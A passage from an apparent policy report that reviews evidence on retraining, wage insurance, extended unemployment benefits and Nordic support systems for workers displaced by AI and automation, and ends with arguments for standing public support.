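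It isn't obvious whether mid-career workers would gain more or less. They have work experience, and many have good basic skills, so they might pass the screening more easily and learn faster. But they have more pay to recover. A sector programme that moves someone from a part-time shop job to a technical support job may raise their earnings by $5,000, while the same job could be a pay cut for a former software developer. Roodman and Massenkoff caution that sector programmes are not designed for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to regain their former incomes.

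Another reason for caution is that training may help older workers less. An earlier international review of employment programmes, as summarised by CBS News, found that training had smaller average effects on them and on youths than on other participants. Effects were larger for women and the long-term unemployed. Programmes were also more likely to show positive effects in a recession, which is encouraging if layoffs come in waves. However, the review included studies that did not use a lottery, and it averaged over many kinds of programme.

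Non-randomised studies of federal training can find much larger gains than randomised trials, partly because people who choose training may differ from those who don't. One such study, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, reports gains of as much as $3,000 a quarter for workers from occupations exposed to AI, a result that randomised trials have not yet tested. Jacobs notes there is little evidence of any kind on how retraining affects people displaced by automation, and argues that future trials should recruit them specifically.

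Even a suitable course may prepare someone for the wrong occupation. Organisers told researchers that they struggle to predict which skills employers will want, and Jacobs reports that workers often leave one occupation at risk of automation and retrain for another that is also at risk. Someone who trained for technical support a few years ago learned skills that were in demand, but AI can now do part of that work. A trial that ended before the technology changed would not measure the training's later loss of value.

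### Job seekers who are pushed back in the queue

A trial can also exaggerate the benefit of a programme that makes it harder for other job seekers to find work. Suppose 1,000 people are competing for 550 jobs, and a programme helps 500 of them, chosen by lottery. Afterwards, 60 percent of those it helped and 50 percent of the others find work, so the trial shows a gain of ten percentage points. Without the programme, 55 percent of each group would have found work. Half of the apparent gain is therefore harm to the people who were not chosen, and the programme has not increased the number of people in work.

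Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested for this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, a French experiment that offered intensive job-search help to educated, unemployed young people. One lottery decided what share of eligible job seekers in each of 235 areas would be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. A second decided which individuals would be offered it. The researchers could then compare people who missed out in areas where many others got help with people in areas where nobody did.

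After eight months, job seekers who were offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. The overall benefit was very small. The gains did not last, and they came partly at the expense of job seekers who were not offered help, particularly where the labour market was weak.

Unlike help with job searches, training can increase the number of people able to do a job. If a hospital has closed beds for lack of nurses, a newly trained nurse fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, without displacing another job seeker. If qualified people already outnumber posts, another graduate adds to the competition. Sector programmes therefore choose industries with unfilled jobs, but the advantage of doing so would shrink if they trained enough people to fill those jobs. Jacobs makes the related point that these programmes may change who gets good jobs without creating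 more of them.

The American trials were mostly too small to reveal this problem. Year Up's 2,544 applicants were spread over eight sites. That is about 320 per site, including those who lost the lottery, which is very few in a city's labour market. A programme that trained tens of thousands of displaced office workers for the same few occupations could lower pay in those occupations and leave other applicants without work. The risk would be greatest if AI reduced hiring across many occupations at once, since the French job seekers left out of the programme suffered most where jobs were already scarce.

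## Comparison studies of retraining and of workers who pay for it themselves

Randomised trials of training have included few mid-career workers and provide little evidence on workers who choose their own courses. Economists study these groups mainly through matched comparisons, which pair each person who retrained with a similar person who did not. This method lets them use the records of a whole state or country, but the people in a pair may still differ in ways the records don't cover.

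### Federal training since 2012

The main US training programme operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which replaced the 1998 law in 2014. Jacobs reports in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* that about 500,000 people a year take part in its two main streams for adults. About 200,000 of them receive training vouchers, which cost about $500 million in total, or $2,500 each. That is less than a fifth of the average cost of a place in the randomised trials. The government spends 50 times as much on Pell Grants, which help undergraduates pay for college, as it does on the vouchers. Around 40 percent of WIOA trainees prepare for low-wage support jobs, such as nursing assistant.

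Federal training reaches few displaced workers. Levy Yeyati counted 37,000 displaced people in training in a recent year, equal to about 3 percent of the 1.1 million long-tenured workers who lost their jobs in an average year from 2023 to 2025.

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Benjamin Hyman of the New York Fed and three colleagues compared WIOA trainees with people who had received only job-search help. They paired trainees with people who had left the system in the same year and had worked in the same broad group of occupations, with similar exposure to AI. They also matched them as closely as possible on age, sex, education, location and several other characteristics. Many of the trainees from the most exposed occupations had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks.

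The first version of the study, from August 2025, covers 2012 to 2023. In the three quarters after training, people from occupations with above-average AI exposure earned about $1,470, or 14 percent, more per quarter than their matches. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. Those who trained for an occupation that was itself highly exposed gained only about $1,040.

A revised version adds data for 2024 and reports results for different years separately. The gain for workers from exposed occupations was about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022 to 2024. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, to new courses in skills that complement AI.

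The sample is a small and unusual part of the programme. Local offices recorded occupations for only 22 percent of training spells, and the main analysis in the first version kept only people with earnings in all six quarters studied, although relaxing the earnings requirement barely changed the result. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the trainees mostly had lower incomes before, averaging $40,000 a year. They could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as the closure of a regional office, and a fair number returned to the same type of job. The study therefore covers people whose work AI might do, whether or not AI displaced them.

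Jacobs and Canedy (2026) report much less encouraging results in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* They analysed 23 million completed spells in the wider WIOA system from 2017 to 2023, including those of people who received only job matching or career advice. Only about 4.5 percent of these included formal training. Where the records were complete enough to tell, 27 percent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Most of the improvement came from higher pay, and few participants moved into less routine work, which is less vulnerable to conventional automation.

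The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because most of Jacobs and Canedy's participants never took a course. Among those who did, 39 percent moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29 percent to jobs with less routine manual work, compared with about 22 percent of the others. The studies also measure different risks. A warehouse packer who becomes a marketing assistant leaves routine work but enters an occupation where AI can do more of the tasks.

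The trends over time also seem to conflict. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share of participants whose pay or type of work improved fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2023, while the gain from training rose in the other study. But that gain is measured against people who only had help with their job search, so it can grow because that group does worse. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since trainees' own earnings after training were also much higher in the most recent years.

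### College courses for unemployed workers in Ohio

In *Further Education During Unemployment*, Leung and Pei (2026) studied a longer and more common form of retraining. They examined 1.9 million claims for unemployment benefit in Ohio between 2004 and 2011. After about 4 percent of these claims, the worker enrolled in a public community college or technical centre within two years. Leung and Pei matched each enrollee with someone who had not enrolled, based on earnings in the three years before the layoff and from the layoff to the start of the course.

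For the first two years, people who enrolled earned $381 a quarter less than their matches, because they were studying instead of working. In the third and fourth years they earned $348 a quarter more, or about 6 percent, but four years after enrolling, the average student still earned less than before the layoff. Among those who enrolled early enough for a ten-year follow-up, the gain over their matches reached 13 percent in the tenth year.

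The early gain came mostly from having a job at all, with little difference in weekly pay between those who were working. By the fourth year, people who had changed industry accounted for all of the gain. Many had moved into health care, where a course can lead to a licence that the job requires. Former manufacturing workers gained 2 percent in the third and fourth years, compared with 9 percent for others, although their gains were still growing.

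Timing made a large difference. People laid off in 2010 and early 2011, who studied during the slump and looked for work during the recovery, gained 8 to 14 percent. Those laid off in 2006 and 2007 finished their courses as unemployment was rising and had no clear gain.

### Why matched studies find larger gains than lotteries

The first WIOA estimate is nearly $6,000 a year and the latest is $12,000, whereas the randomised trials found an average gain of roughly $1,000. Part of the gap arises because trials usually measure the effect of offering training, while matched studies measure the effect of attending it. Leung and Pei point out that in the large WIA trial, access to training funds raised the share of people who trained by only about nine percentage points. The trial could therefore have missed a substantial gain from attending.

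This cannot explain the whole gap. A true gain of $12,000 would appear as $1,000 in a trial only if the offer brought just one extra person into training for every twelve offered a place. That is implausible for a programme in which most lottery winners attend and few losers find a similar course.

Selection is another likely cause. Caseworkers decide who may enter WIOA training, and Hyman and colleagues argue that this makes entry partly a matter of luck. But caseworkers may also favour applicants who seem likely to finish, and those people might have done well without the training. Jacobs and Canedy drew no causal conclusions from their own matched comparison because the records contain no measure of motivation.

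A recovery in earnings that would have happened anyway can also look like a result of training. Suppose a worker who normally earns $10,000 a quarter enrols after their earnings fall to $6,000, and is matched with someone who always earns $6,000. If the trainee's earnings would have returned to normal without the course, the $4,000 gain will still look like an effect of it. The pairs in the WIOA study had similar earnings for three quarters before training, which reduces this problem, but three quarters is a short history.

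The Ohio study's result depends heavily on which past earnings the comparison takes into account. When Leung and Pei left out earnings between layoff and enrolment, the estimated 6 percent gain became a 4 percent loss. Leaving them out made training look worse because the people who enrolled had been doing badly since their layoff.

The strong labour market after the pandemic probably raised the WIOA estimates too. When workers are scarce, employers may hire people they would otherwise overlook, and a certificate can help employers decide whom to hire. The WIA trial, by contrast, enrolled people between 2011 and 2013, when unemployment was high.

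Matched studies do not always exaggerate the gains from training. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015), a review of 207 studies from many countries, found that randomised and non-randomised studies of employment programmes gave similar results on average. In a separate analysis by Leung and Pei, trainees whose courses WIA had funded earned 33 percent less than their matches for two years and then 4 percent more, which is broadly consistent with the WIA trial. A matched study that uses a long earnings history can therefore give results close to those of a randomised trial. The $3,000 figure is best treated as the advantage of selected trainees in an unusually good labour market, and nobody knows how much of it would remain in a recession.

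### Injured workers who entered higher education in Denmark

Admission rules can provide a better comparison than matching if they let some people study and exclude similar people. Humlum, Munch and Plato (2023), in *Changing Tracks*, used such a rule to study Danish workers who had lost physical ability in an accident at work. A trained carpenter can go straight into a degree in construction architecture, but a landscape gardener with similar training must first complete high school. Before their accidents, workers with and without direct access had similar earnings, school grades and family backgrounds.

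Injured workers who took a degree because they had this access went on to earn 25 percent more than before the accident. Similar workers without access ended up living entirely on disability benefits. The state's spending on education paid for itself four times over through savings on those benefits and higher tax revenue. Humlum and Plato later found in *Reskilling and Resilience* that retraining also prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers.

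The degrees took three to four years, and injured workers almost never used shorter courses. The workers also built on what they already knew. Humlum told the American Economic Association, in *Rebuilding careers* (2025), that no craft workers or coal miners in the data had taken up programming.

The Danish results are the strongest evidence that long retraining can return experienced workers to employment when they are close to being permanently excluded from it. But the large return to the state depends on those workers otherwise spending their lives on benefits. Reskilling workers without injuries cost the government money. The degrees also moved people from physical jobs into office and professional work, where AI exposure is highest. A translator whose work AI has taken over would need to move into a different kind of work, and the Danish results do not establish that such a route exists.

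### Retraining without public support

Very few displaced workers retrain through college, and almost none of those in these studies did so without public money. Leung and Pei find that about 4 percent of benefit claims in Ohio led to enrolment within two years. *The Effect of Job Displacement on College Enrollment*, by Minaya, Moore and Scott-Clayton, reports that close to 10 percent of Ohio workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs enrolled, but it includes four-year colleges, which Leung and Pei leave out. Much of this enrolment would have happened anyway, and only about one displaced worker in a hundred went to college because of the layoff. Of those who enrolled, 29 percent completed a degree.

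Most of this retraining takes place outside government training programmes. In Leung and Pei's data, nearly 88,000 unemployed workers enrolled in public colleges and technical centres, compared with 27,000 who trained through WIA. But people who enrol directly pay only part of the cost. The average student paid $5,976 out of pocket, about 29 percent of the $20,635 it cost to provide the course. Many could also draw unemployment benefit while they studied.

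No clean comparison exists between workers who retrain with public support and similar workers who have none, so nobody can say what share would manage to retrain without it. Leung and Pei's figures allow a rough calculation of what would change if students had to pay the full cost. The calculation assumes that earnings gains stay the same and last until retirement, that tax takes a quarter of them, and that gains count for 2 percent less for each year they are delayed.

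| | With public subsidy | Without subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the student | $5,976 | $20,635 |
| Lifetime gain after tax, before paying for the course | $37,056 | $37,056 |
| Years until the gain covers the cost | 8 | About 18 |
| Age at that point, if the student enrols at 35 | 43 | 53 |
| Age at that point, if the student enrols at 50 | 58 | 68 |

At full price, the average course would still be worth taking for a 35-year-old, but a 50-year-old who retires at 66 would lose money on it. On these figures, the subsidy matters most for older workers, because the course pays off before they retire only if it is subsidized.

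### Lost income and borrowing

Workers who retrain may give up more in wages than they pay in fees. The average Ohio student took about a year and a half from the first term to the last. A former clerk who turned down a $28,000 warehouse job for that long would forgo $42,000 in pay, about seven times the subsidised cost of the course. The average loss in Ohio was far smaller, because most people had no job to give up when they enrolled. They started almost a year after their layoff on average, and many of the similar workers they were compared with were also still out of work.

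More demanding courses cost more in lost income. Students at technical centres earned $990 a quarter less than the people they were matched with for the first two years, or almost $8,000 in total, then earned 10 percent more in the third and fourth years. Workers without savings may be unable to wait that long. When the government extended unemployment benefit by ten weeks, enrolment in Ohio rose by about 10 percent, or 1,200 people a year, which suggests that living costs keep people from enrolling.

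In principle, workers could borrow against their later earnings. Leung and Pei estimate the average student's return at 15 percent a year, well above the 6.8 percent interest on a federal student loan at the time. About half of Ohio's community college students did borrow, typically around $4,500. But these loans were mostly small and came on top of grants, and federal lending is also a form of public support. Private lenders are reluctant to lend to people between jobs, which is the central problem in Beraja and Zorzi's model.

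The average return also leaves out a large risk. Only 26 percent of the Ohio students earned a credential within four years, and they accounted for 38 percent of all the students' earnings growth. Someone who borrows the full cost and drops out could end up with the debt and little of the gain.

### What employers provide

Employers mostly train people they intend to keep, as in the New York Fed survey that Barr cited. Evidence on how often employers pay to retrain former staff is very limited.

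Some employers train newcomers through the public system, but on a very small scale. Of the nearly 24 million spells in Jacobs and Canedy's data, about 12,900 involved a registered apprenticeship and 24,700 involved training customised for an employer. Where the outcome is known, 71 percent of participants in each of these kinds of training ended up with better pay or less routine work, compared with 59 percent of those in ordinary occupational courses. But apprentices already have an employer willing to take them on, so the difference probably overstates what an apprenticeship would do for the average displaced worker.

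### Age

Older workers retrain much less often than younger ones, even when the state pays. The American Economic Association reports that in Denmark, roughly 30 percent of injured workers in their twenties and thirties went back to school, compared with 7 percent of those in their forties and almost nobody over 50. Education there is free or nearly free, and injured workers receive an income while they study.

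Workers over 50 may be right not to retrain, since they have few years left to benefit. The low enrolment rate among people in their forties is harder to explain. Humlum and colleagues estimate that spending on retraining would pay for itself for about a third of injured workers aged 40 to 50, and that the next worker who could be persuaded to enrol would gain about $75,000. The margins of error are wide, especially for the gain to workers.

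Some of the obstacles are practical. Cutting travel time to a college by an hour would raise enrolment by about three percentage points. Counsellors and caseworkers told the researchers that many older workers did not know which courses were open to them. Taxes and lost benefits took away about 68 percent of the extra earnings, which gave workers less reason to study.

In Ohio, by contrast, students aged 40 and over gained about as much as younger ones. Age therefore seems to limit who enrolls and how long the benefit lasts more than how much students gain each year.

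### Changing occupation without a course

Many people change occupation without formal retraining. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 73 percent of participants with complete enough records found work in a different occupation. The records are more complete for trainees, who make up about a third of the people whose progress the researchers could score. Even if all these trainees changed occupation, more than half of the people who changed would have had no WIOA training. Some may have paid for a course elsewhere, but Ohio's low college enrolment rates suggest that most did not.

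A change of occupation is not always a success, and these figures leave out people who found no work. Among participants who found work, 58 percent of those without formal training improved their pay or moved to less routine work, compared with 61 percent of trainees. This small difference doesn't measure the effect of training, because trainees had started from much lower pay. It does suggest that many displaced workers can move to other work with little or no help if other employers value what they already know.

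## Natural experiments in income support and comparisons between countries

Governments seldom allocate support by lottery, but their rules and officials sometimes divide similar people almost as arbitrarily. Economists call these situations natural experiments. For example, one official may approve claims that a colleague would reject, so the outcome of a borderline claim depends on who happens to handle it. A programme may also have a minimum age, and people who lose their jobs just before and just after reaching it should be alike in most other ways.

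Suppose that a lenient official approves 80 claims in 100, a strict one approves 50, and claims are assigned to them at random. If the lenient official's claimants later earn $3,000 a year more on average, the 30 extra approvals must account for the whole difference, so each raised earnings by an average of $10,000 a year. This figure applies only to borderline claims, because both officials would decide the clearest ones the same way. A comparison around an age limit covers only people close to that age.

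### Lenient and strict investigators

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US programme dating from 1962, helped people who lost their jobs because of imports or because production moved abroad. It paid for retraining and extended their unemployment benefits for up to three years while they trained. An investigator at the Department of Labor decided whether trade had caused the layoffs at a plant, and approval covered everyone who lost a job there within a set period.

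In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) used differences between these investigators to study about 300,000 displaced workers. The department assigned cases mainly by workload. Hyman measured each investigator's leniency by the share of other cases they approved, then compared workers from the same narrow industry, adjusting for investigators' experience and specialisation. A case was about 6 percentage points more likely to be approved if it went to an investigator whose approval rate was 10 percentage points higher.

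Over ten years, workers with approval earned about $50,000 more than similar workers without it. They gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while training and earned more afterwards, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. About two-thirds of the total gain came from working more and one-third from higher pay. Where unemployment was high, approval also made workers 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market.

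The gain faded only in states where training was short. Hyman suggests that short courses taught skills that soon went out of date, which would be a serious problem for people retraining while AI improves. But states with longer courses may have differed in other ways, and workers were not randomly assigned to states. Hyman also attributes most of the effect to training, but the study cannot separate it from the effect of extended benefits because the investigators' decisions determined access to both.

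The $50,000 estimate may be too high. It is an average for everyone who qualified, and an earlier evaluation found that only 25 to 45 percent of those offered TAA used it. If the others gained nothing, participants must have gained an average of $111,000 to $200,000 each over ten years. That is 41 to 74 percent of what these workers typically earned before the layoff, which is a lot to expect from courses that mostly lasted two years or less. Take-up may have been higher in borderline cases, but the finding that workers gained is still more credible than the estimated amount.

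An official 2012 evaluation reached the opposite conclusion. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed people and estimated the programme's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. By the fourth year, participants had almost caught up in earnings and employment, but this did not make up for the time they had spent training. The evaluation ended that year, and many participants had finished their courses during the Great Recession. Matching may also have missed differences between people who did and did not enrol.

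Even with the larger gains Hyman found, the programme did not pay for itself from the government's point of view. Its return to society was between 0 and 9.1 percent a year, depending on how much the taxes that fund it harm the economy. Hyman also left out anyone who had earned $50,000 or more in any year before the petition, so the study provides little evidence about well-paid professionals.

### Wage insurance from the age of 50

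Wage insurance is a temporary payment that covers part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. From 2009, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program offered it to people aged 50 and over as an alternative to training. It usually covered half the gap for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, for workers whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. A clerk whose salary fell from $40,000 to $28,000 would have received $500 a month and reached the maximum after 20 months.

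Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the minimum age for wage insurance. Both groups could get TAA training and extended benefits, so the comparison measures what wage insurance added. US disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which reduces employment. To allow for this, the researchers looked for a similar change at 50 among workers who could not get wage insurance at any age because the government had denied their TAA petitions.

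Two years after job loss, employment was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the age limit than just below it among workers with approved petitions, and 7.7 points lower among those with denied petitions. Hyman and colleagues treat the difference between these two figures, about 16 points, as the effect of wage insurance. Nearly half of that estimate therefore depends on the assumption that disability rules would have affected both groups equally. Disability rules loosen again at 55 while wage insurance stays the same, and employment also fell at that age among workers with approved petitions, which supports the assumption.

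Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect had faded to zero by the end of the fourth. Over those four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more, excluding the insurance payments, than similar workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Eligible workers went back to work about three months sooner, which accounts for most of the gain in earnings.

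Starting pay and employer quality were no lower for workers eligible for wage insurance, although critics might expect people to accept worse jobs if the government tops up their pay. Job offers tend to get worse the longer someone is out of work, so returning to work early may have offset any willingness to accept less. Eligible workers changed industry no more often than others, despite supporters' hopes that wage insurance would also encourage people to move into growing industries.

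The programme also did not noticeably increase the share of workers who eventually returned to work. About 80 percent of workers just below the age limit found a job within four years. Eligibility raised this share by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, though the margin of error allows for an increase of up to 6.4 points. Wage insurance therefore shortened absences from work, but there is little evidence that it prevented permanent ones.

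The scheme saved the government money. Higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits were worth $10,818 per eligible worker, while payments and administration probably cost about $3,100. Slightly more than half of the $10,818 came from lower spending on unemployment benefits, which lasted unusually long under TAA. A scheme for people with ordinary unemployment benefits would save less on benefits, but the extra tax revenue alone would have covered the cost here.

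The result might not hold for a national programme. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, so employers had no reason to lower their pay offers. If millions of job seekers had wage insurance, employers might offer less, and insured workers could take jobs from uninsured ones. The rules matter too. A Canadian trial that covered 75 percent of the gap between old and new pay had modest effects, and it required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks. More than 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found new jobs took longer than that.

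It isn't clear whether wage insurance or training does more for displaced workers in the long run. In an earlier study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) found that the two may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance has a practical advantage for older workers, because they can start a new job at once.

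### Why trade assistance reached few people

A programme can help its participants without reaching most of the people it is meant for. As many as 2 million Americans lost jobs because of Chinese imports in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered only about 130,000 workers a year on average, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

The main obstacle was proving that trade had caused the job loss. According to Equitable Growth, the government approved none of the 26 applications it received in roughly the programme's first six years, because Congress had written strict conditions and officials interpreted them even more strictly. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then took a harder line. The approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent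 in 1981 and 1982, and applications also dropped, perhaps because many workers thought the programme had closed.

From 1974, officials had to decide each petition within 60 days, but many workers who qualified still waited months or years after losing their jobs before they received any services. In one survey of eligible workers, only 53 percent knew that wage insurance was available.

Proving that AI caused a layoff could be even harder than proving that trade did. In trade cases, investigators could look for falling sales, rising imports or a factory abroad. A firm that adopts AI may also be losing customers, cutting costs and reorganising at the same time. It may also stop hiring instead of laying people off, and a young person who can't find work as a result has no layoff to investigate.

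TAA has been closed to new applicants since 2022, when Congress let its authorisation lapse. As of March 2026, it served only workers whose petitions the government had already approved, and the Trump administration had proposed to end it. Hyman's results and those on wage insurance therefore describe help that workers displaced today cannot get from the programme.

### Longer unemployment benefits

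Most displaced workers depend on ordinary unemployment benefits, which last 26 weeks in most American states. Longer benefits can lengthen unemployment in two ways. People may search less hard or turn down more offers, which delays their return to work. Others who would have given up may keep looking because benefits usually require it, so they are counted as unemployed for longer even though the benefits aren't keeping them out of jobs.

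During the Great Recession, the US government extended unemployment benefits to up to 99 weeks, with different limits in different states and months. People who had been unemployed for equally long could therefore have very different amounts of benefit left, which helped researchers separate the effect of remaining benefits from the effect of time already spent unemployed. States with more unemployment usually had longer benefits, so researchers had to adjust for this. *Recent Extensions of U.S. Unemployment Benefits* (Robert Valletta, 2014) estimated that ten extra weeks of benefits lengthened unemployment by about a week and a half.

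*The Effect of Extended Unemployment Insurance Benefits* (Farber, Rothstein and Valletta, 2015) covers both the extension and its later withdrawal. In both periods, longer benefits had little or no effect on how quickly people found jobs, but they reduced the number who left the labour force. The withdrawal lowered labour-force participation by about 0.1 percentage points in early 2014, or roughly 250,000 people.

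This should reassure anyone worried that benefits discourage work, at least in a weak labour market where even a determined search often fails. It is weaker evidence that longer benefits remedy exclusion. Some recipients may have continued to report a job search only because the rules required it, and there is little evidence that the extra weeks led them to jobs. The household survey used in both studies follows people for 16 months at most, so it can't show how many of those who stopped looking did so for good. Levy Yeyati had to assume that share.

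Extra weeks of benefits also don't help people who never claim. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that US claims did not rise with unemployment in 2026. Eligibility depends on past wages, so many graduates looking for a first job don't qualify. If AI mainly reduces hiring of young people, as the payroll data suggest, many of the people affected won't qualify for unemployment benefits.

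### Job loss in seven European countries

Differences between countries are harder to interpret, partly because researchers measure losses in different ways. Estimates for France alone range from 16 to 36 percent of earnings. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022) removed this problem by applying the same method to official records from seven countries. They selected workers aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years with their employer and lost their jobs when a workplace with at least 50 staff shrank by 30 percent or more. They matched each one with a similar person who had not lost a job in this way.

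| Country | Earnings after 1 year | Earnings after 5 years | Chance of being in work after 5 years | Daily pay after 5 years, if working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 points | −4% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 points | −8% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 points | −7% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 points | −11% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 points | −5% |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 points | −7% |
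| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 points | −16% |

Countries differ most in whether displaced workers return to work. Displaced workers in Portugal were far less likely than those in Sweden to find new jobs, though those who did lost less daily pay. Of the workers displaced in 2010 in Spain, Italy and Portugal, 15 to 25 percent had still not returned to work five years later. Permanent withdrawal from work accounts for about three-quarters or more of the employment loss in these countries, and women were more likely than men to withdraw.

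These figures are among the strongest evidence that job loss can keep people out of work for many years. Early retirement is an unlikely explanation, since nobody in the study was over 50 just before losing their job. Southern Europe entered a severe debt crisis soon after 2010, but Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern when they included other years. The study covers all kinds of mass layoffs, but does not identify those caused by automation.

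The figures are not comparable with the 25 percent loss that Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in the United States. Their study compared displaced workers with people who stayed with the same employer throughout, and Bertheau and colleagues show that this choice alone can double the estimated loss. Part of the apparent gap between the United States and Scandinavia may therefore come from the difference in method.

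### Denmark and Sweden

Denmark makes it fairly easy for employers to dismiss people and spends heavily on helping them afterwards. Workers can join an unemployment insurance fund, which pays benefits for up to two years. Benefits replace as much as 90 percent of former pay for low earners, but because benefits are capped, the share is much smaller for people who earn more. Recipients must look for work and take part in job counselling, work placements or training.

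Sweden gives employees more protection against dismissal, with rules that generally favour those who have worked longest. It also has job-security councils, which employers and unions run under collective agreements. Employers pay a small percentage of their wage bill into these councils every year, so the money is available before any layoffs. When a firm announces job cuts, a council can assign each worker an adviser, help with applications and pay for short courses, often before the job has ended. The first council for private-sector office staff opened in the 1970s, but most manual workers in private firms did not get one until 2004.

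In 2022 the Swedish government added a study grant for people in mid-career. It replaces up to 80 percent of lost pay, below a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. The grant addresses the loss of income that keeps many Americans from retraining. A public agency also began to offer basic career advice to people whose employers have no collective agreement.

Neither country requires displaced workers to prove that imports or machines cost them their jobs. Swedish councils can therefore act within weeks, whereas TAA investigators first had to establish the cause. But the councils' placement rates include people who would have found work anyway.

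The Nordic systems look successful compared with those of southern Europe, and they may well be. The VATT Institute for Economic Research credited them in the title of a 2022 press release, *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss*. In the study itself, Bertheau and colleagues note that losses are smallest where the welfare state is most generous, but they did not establish that generosity causes the difference.

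Seven countries are too few to separate the effects of one policy from those of another. Denmark and Sweden both combine generous benefits with retraining and strong unions, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters, or whether they work only together. The two countries also differ from Spain and Italy in unemployment, wage-setting and the share of women in work. Displaced workers in France lose almost as little as those in Denmark and Sweden, although France has neither Danish dismissal rules nor Swedish job-security councils. Austria also has a substantial welfare state, but its displaced workers lose about twice as much.

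The comparison may understate the effect of the Nordic systems because it measures earnings before tax and leaves out benefits. Two workers who each lose 12 percent of their earnings could have very different incomes if only one receives generous support. To isolate the effect of a single policy, researchers need to compare people in the same country who face the same employers and differ only in the help they can get, as Americans just under and just over 50 did.

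## The case for and against standing public support

Displaced workers often lose a lot, and some kinds of help have reduced their losses. That alone does not oblige a government to act, because governments leave many other losses to individuals, their families or their insurers. Advocates of structural support need to explain why displaced workers cannot protect themselves, or why other people owe them something.

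### Missing insurance

Private insurers cover fires and illness but not the decline of an occupation. Suppose an insurer sold a policy that pays $20,000 to anyone whose occupation collapses. Half of its customers face a yearly risk of 2 percent and the other half 10 percent, but the insurer cannot tell them apart, so it has to charge everyone at least $1,200 a year. That is three times the safer workers' expected payout, so many of them cancel. If they all do, the price rises to $2,000. Economists call this adverse selection. Many workers would also file claims at the same time, since software that can process insurance paperwork at one firm can soon do so at others.

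A government can require everyone to join an insurance scheme, and it can borrow to pay a wave of claims. Workers might instead save or insure each other through employers and unions, as in Sweden's job-security councils, but neither alternative would reach most Americans. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey cited by Equitable Growth, 37 percent of respondents could not have covered a $400 purchase with cash or its equivalent, and only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. A drawback of compulsory insurance is that people in safe occupations pay for those in risky ones.

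### Skills as collateral

Displaced workers struggle to borrow for retraining partly because a bank cannot repossess a nursing course the way it can repossess a van if the borrower stops paying.

The average course in Ohio would have been worth taking for a 35-year-old even at full price, so workers of that age needed credit more than a subsidy. This is a strong objection to free courses for younger workers, and it may justify public loans rather than grants. A government could lend the full cost and collect repayments only while the borrower earns enough, which would also protect people who drop out.

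Tax gives the government a reason to go somewhat further. Suppose a course costs $20,000 and raises a worker's lifetime earnings by $24,000, of which $6,000 goes in tax. Society gains $4,000, but the worker keeps only $18,000 and would lose $2,000 by enrolling. A grant of $2,000 to $6,000 would remove that loss at no net cost to the government, if the worker would not have enrolled without it.

Neither argument justifies public funding for a 50-year-old's course if it costs more than it will ever add to earnings. Only fairness, or savings in benefits like those in Denmark, could justify it.

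### Harm to other job seekers

Displacement can also harm people who never worked for the firm. In Levy Yeyati's model, one extra worker displaced at the peak costs others in the queue for new work about 1.3 years of average earnings.

But cash payments do not shorten a queue, and a charge on layoffs would address the problem more directly. The argument therefore supports extra training places and placement staff better than it supports longer benefits. It is also the best argument for making support permanent, since colleges cannot hire and train instructors in the month that layoffs begin. At the average cost of $13,000 per place, a reserve of 100,000 places would cost about $1.3 billion a year if it had no other use, but colleges could offer the places to other adults in years with few layoffs. The case still depends on adjustment capacity, which nobody has measured.

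Some supporters worry about political instability. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, said that job losses from AI "could destabilize our country and our democracy" (Boak, 2026, *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group*). Equitable Growth cites research that links weak responses to economic disruption with the rise of right-wing populism. It is less clear whether public help prevents such a reaction. A 1971 assessment concluded that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had failed to reduce opposition to free trade, but TAA had barely begun to approve applications by then, so the finding is weak evidence about programmes that reach people.

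### Compensation that could be paid

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that a government could tax the people who gain from lower tariffs, compensate those who lose income, and leave nobody worse off. The same reasoning applies to automation if

**gains > losses × (1 + cost of transferring each dollar)**

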